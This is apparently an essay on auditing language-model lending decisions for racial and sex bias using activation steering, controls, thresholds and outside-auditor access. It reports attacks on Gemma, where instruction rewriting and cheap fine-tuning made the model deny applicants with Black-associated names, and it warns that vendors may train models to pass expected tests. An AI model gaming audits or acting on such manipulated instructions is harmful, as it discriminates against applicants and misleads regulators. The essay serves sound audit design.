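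They tried two of these attacks on Gemma. In the first, another language model repeatedly rewrote the mortgage underwriter's instructions. It kept the versions that lowered approvals for Black-associated names while leaving approvals for White-associated names roughly where they were. After seven rounds, the researchers tested the best instructions from each of four searches on 500 new pairs of applications:

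| Search | Did the instructions mention names? | Approved, White-associated names | Approved, Black-associated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Yes | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| **2** | Yes | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| **3** | No | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| **4** | No | 19.6% | 17.8% |

None of the four instructions mentioned race, but the two that produced the largest gaps told the model to consider the applicant's name, which a lender could hardly call neutral. The other two asked for applicants who fit an established mold, which is closer to what a careless lender might write. One of them still halved the approval rate for Black-associated names relative to White-associated ones.

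In the second attack, the researchers retrained 5,888 of the model's 12 billion parameters for less than a dollar, and the model began to deny applicants with Black-associated names. But the training directly rewarded those denials. Almost any model that can distinguish these names from others would probably learn to do the same, so nearly every model would fail a requirement to withstand such training.

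A more useful requirement would cover changes a customer might make innocently. Tripathy and Buckmann cite evidence that training a model for an unrelated purpose can accidentally weaken its safeguards. An auditor could train the model on a lender's past files, with no instruction about race, and then repeat the matched-pair test.

The steering requirement also needs a limit on steering strength, because strong enough steering will change any model's decisions, and a check for disruption. Without that check, a careless auditor could pass a model like Llama, which steering disrupted without reliably changing its decisions.

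### Finding the group information

An auditor first needs names or texts that define the group. Cyberey and colleagues keep these separate from the files on which they test the model. They use one part of the names or texts to compute possible steering vectors and another to choose among the vectors and set the scale. The texts must bring out the group difference but don't have to be about credit or crime, so different auditors could reuse them across tasks.

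The choice of texts still affects the result. In the criminal trial experiments, Cyberey and colleagues built two race vectors for each model from different collections of writing. Their cosine similarity, which would be 1 if they pointed the same way, ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. In Ministral-8B it was 0.68, and the vectors raised convictions by 6.61 and 6.39 points per unit. In Saul-7B it was 0.58, and the estimates differed by a factor of four. Low similarity is therefore a warning, but an auditor can't use it to determine which vector is more reliable. A standard could require auditors to use two collections from independent sources and report both results.

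The standard also needs a rule for choosing the layer. Tripathy and Buckmann tried 24 layers and seven strengths, or 168 combinations, for each kind of application. If steering had no real effect, testing each combination at the 5% level would still flag about eight by chance. An auditor who reported only the largest effect would exaggerate the effect of steering.

There are at least three possible rules:

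- **Choose the layer from separate texts**, as Cyberey and colleagues do, by how well the vector separates the groups there. This is cheap, but the decision may depend on a different layer.
- **Test every layer** and correct for the number of tests. This is thorough but makes small effects harder to detect.
- **Split the test files in half**, use one half to find the layer with the largest effect, and measure the effect on the other half.

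The third seems best for an audit, because it looks where the decision is most sensitive but measures the effect on fresh files.

### How hard to push

A sensible limit is the variation among real applications. Suppose $\hat{v}$ is the group direction, scaled to length 1, and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The position of application $i$ along that direction is:

$$p_i = (h_i - \bar{h})\cdot\hat{v}$$

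The auditor finds the 5th and 95th percentiles of these positions, $q_5$ and $q_{95}$, and moves every application first to one and then to the other:

$$h_i(q) = h_i + (q - p_i)\,\hat{v}$$

The effect is the difference in approval rates, $E = A(q_5) - A(q_{95})$, where $A(q)$ is the share of applications the model approves at position $q$. Real applications reach both of these positions, but not the position produced by a push of 40 times the average difference. Even so, a position may never occur together with the rest of an application's contents, so the auditor also needs controls.

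### Controls for disruption

The simplest control moves each file the same distance in a random direction. If the auditor tries $m$ random directions and $k$ of them have at least as large an effect as the group direction, the p-value is:

$$p = \frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

With 99 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions usually has little to do with anything the model computes. The group direction could beat all 99 just because it is related to something the model computes.

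Two further controls make the test stricter. The first is a within-group placebo, a vector built from the difference between two sets of names from the same group and scaled up to the length of the real vector. The second is a vector for something that shouldn't matter, such as the month an application arrived. If the month vector changes approvals as much as the race vector does, the model may simply be fragile.

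The auditor also has to check that the model still works. It should put nearly all its probability on the permitted answers and still approve applicants with high credit scores more often than those with low scores. The standard should set the minimum for each check before testing begins.

### Thresholds and a second auditor

Someone has to set the tolerance, the largest effect that still counts as a pass. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) describes audits in which whoever commissions the audit sets it. A vendor that commissions its own audit could choose a generous tolerance after seeing the result. The four-fifths rule is a precedent for a simple threshold that everyone knows in advance.

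A standard should also specify how to handle uncertainty. One option is to pass a model only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies within the threshold, fail it only if the whole interval lies outside, and treat any other result as inconclusive. Without such a rule, a vendor could pass by testing so few files that the auditor would be unlikely to find anything.

A second auditor should then repeat the work with different names and texts. At first, both auditors should use the same applications, because changing the applications alone can change the result. Biswas and colleagues divided test data among 20 simulated auditors of one model. When the auditors' data differed most, the middle 90% of their estimates of the gap between groups spanned 1.81 on a scale from −1 to 1.

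The second auditor also has to be independent. In another simulation, 20 honest auditors pooled their counts with two who were secretly helping the developer, and those two made a clearly unfair model look fair by submitting invented figures. Biswas and colleagues designed a defense that gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent over time, but with only two auditors it's simpler to publish both results separately.

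### Testing the version in use

A borrower can learn little from a report on "Gemma" if the lender has retrained the model or written its own instructions. The auditor should record the exact weights, instructions, numerical precision, cut-off, and any other software involved in the decision. A digital fingerprint of the weights would let someone check later whether the lender had changed them.

Other software matters because a language model may not make the decision alone. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models usually do worse than established credit models on data in tables, and that researchers have proposed combining the two. For example, a language model might read an applicant's documents and pass a summary score to a conventional model. The auditor should alter the language model's activations and measure the effect on the final decision, because a large change in the score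 might not affect the decision, while a small change might reverse it for an applicant near the cut-off.

### An example of an audit report

Suppose a lender uses a language model to approve or deny mortgages (all the numbers here are invented). Before testing, the auditor and the regulator agree on a threshold of 1 percentage point. The auditor uses 2,000 applications to choose a layer for each attribute and another 2,000 for the measurements, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses:

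| Test | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap in approvals on matched pairs, names only** | 0.2 points (−0.3 to 0.7) | 0.1 points (−0.3 to 0.5) |
| **Change in approvals across the natural range** | 6.0 points (4.9 to 7.1) | 4.1 points (3.1 to 5.1) |
| **Random directions with at least that effect** | 0 of 99 | 23 of 99 |
| **Within-group placebo of equal length** | 0.5 points | 3.8 points |
| **Month of application, equal length** | 0.4 points | 3.5 points |
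| **Probability on permitted answers** | 99% | 97% |
| **Second auditor's estimate across the natural range** | 5.2 points | −0.6 points |
| **Internal finding** | Decisions depend on racial information | Inconclusive |

A positive number means fewer approvals for Black applicants or for women. The model passes both matched-pair tests because the intervals lie within 1 point of zero.

The internal result for sex fails the controls. Moving applications along the sex direction changes approvals by 4.1 points, but many random directions have as large an effect (p = 0.24). A placebo built only from women's names has almost the same effect, and the second auditor gets a small effect in the opposite direction. The layer chosen for sex seems to be one where almost any push changes decisions. The check on permitted answers didn't reveal this, because a disrupted model can still give a valid answer.

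The auditor shouldn't report either that the model discriminates by sex or that it passed the internal test. The auditor also shouldn't keep trying layers until one gives a clear answer. The standard could allow one repeat, on fresh files, at a backup layer the auditor named in advance.

The result for race holds under every control, yet the matched pairs showed almost no effect. These results could be consistent if changing the name moves an application across only a tenth of the natural range and the effect is proportional. A name change would then alter approvals by about 0.6 points, which is within the interval from the matched pairs. Most of the range would come from other clues, such as the neighborhood, the applicant's school or the wording of the file.

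The auditor then builds new matched pairs that change the name, neighborhood and school together but keep the finances the same. These changes cover about 60% of the range, which predicts a gap of 3.6 points. If the new pairs show a gap of about that size, the lender has an ordinary problem that the first matched pairs missed. If they show no gap, the auditor should suspect that the race vector also contains something else, such as information about income.

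### Who can get access?

All these internal tests require reading and changing a model's activations, but auditors of commercial language models can typically only submit queries, as Biswas and colleagues note. Biswas and colleagues also won't rely on a developer's disclosures about its own system, because an auditor can't independently verify them.

In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for white-box audits and discussed ways to protect trade secrets, such as having auditors work in a secure room at the company or imposing legal duties on them. Cyberey and colleagues point out that the 2024 paper did not set out a concrete method for such an audit, and they intend their own procedure to provide one.

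Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, an outside body that certifies a system can request the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable ways of checking compliance have proved insufficient. This provision matters little for lending and hiring, where developers generally assess their own compliance without an outside certifier.

Often the lender doesn't have the weights either. It may buy a vendor's tool that sends each file to another company's closed model. Only the model's developer can then run the internal tests, although the lender and the vendor wrote the instructions and chose the cut-off.

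One compromise is for the developer to run the auditor's code and return only the results. The auditor would need to verify that the developer had tested the right model, and could do so by submitting unannounced files to the live product and comparing its answers and scores with those the test model gave before any steering. The published report would need to include effect sizes and control results, but not the vectors or weights.

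### The auditor agreements of late 2026

AI developers gave some outside evaluators much deeper access in late 2026, though none of the agreements was for fairness audits. As recently as June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication.

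Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

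Even narrow categories of material that developers may withhold can cover a lot. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. In a fairness audit, a developer might argue that the choice of layer or the size of the activations reveals the model's architecture. A standard could let the developer withhold those details but require it to publish the effects, intervals and controls. The category for privileged material is also a concern, because Workday has already used privilege to withhold its bias testing.

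In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended).

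In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say that the scope is too narrow. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

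*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit. But a biased lending model may already have rejected applicants, so a fairness report should include the results from before and after the fix.

Anthropic also says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Agreements like these weaken the claim that trade secrets make internal access impossible. But access isn't sufficient. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

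### Training to the test

Cyberey and colleagues warn that vendors may train a model to do well on the tests they expect without fixing the underlying problem. They make this point about black-box tests, but it also applies to internal tests. If a vendor knew which texts would define the race direction, it could train the model until that direction had no effect, but the model might still use race in a way the texts didn't capture.

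An auditor can make the tests harder to game by keeping some names and texts secret, replacing them regularly, and having the second auditor collect new ones. Checking internal results against matched pairs also helps, because a vendor would have to game both tests at once. Doing that across many unpredictable tests of both kinds might be harder than fixing the model.

### What would an internal audit cost?

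In the example, testing one attribute with matched pairs takes 4,000 model runs. The internal test takes 408,000, about a hundred times as many, because it moves each of 2,000 files to two positions along 102 directions (the group direction, 99 random ones, the placebo and the month). At 300 tokens per run, that is about 122 million tokens, which a modern data-center processor could probably handle in a few hours with a model of Gemma's size.

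Computing is therefore a small part of the cost for a small model. Most of the money would go to specialists, legal agreements and the second auditor, and auditors would have to repeat some of the work whenever the vendor changed the weights. A regulator could keep costs down by requiring internal tests only for widely used models or when other evidence raises suspicion. If hundreds of lenders used the same underlying model, they could share the cost of finding the group directions, and each could then test its own instructions and cut-off.

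### Is it too early for a standard?

The methods may not be ready to standardize. Internal measurements don't yet predict decisions reliably, and nobody knows how often a steering test would flag a fair lending model or pass a biased one. Researchers have mostly tested small models with public weights, and even those respond to steering at different layers, so a standard based on one model could miss the problem in another. An official pass mark could also give companies a certificate to show in court before anyone knew how reliable it was.

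These are good reasons not to set a mandatory pass mark now, but weaker reasons to have no standard at all, because much of the uncertainty comes from researchers using different vectors, layers, strengths and controls. A reporting standard could require anyone who publishes an internal audit to state these choices, run the same controls and report inconclusive results, without defining which models are acceptable.

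Researchers could then measure auditors' error rates on models with planted biases. If independent auditors found most of the planted biases and rarely flagged models without them, regulators would have a basis for setting a threshold. If not, the reporting standard would have let researchers discover this at little expense, before any lender had to rely on the test.

The EU still has time to take this approach, because its requirements for hiring and lending systems don't apply until December 2027 and the draft bias standard isn't final. The standard's drafters could add optional guidance on reporting internal tests while basing compliance on other evidence.
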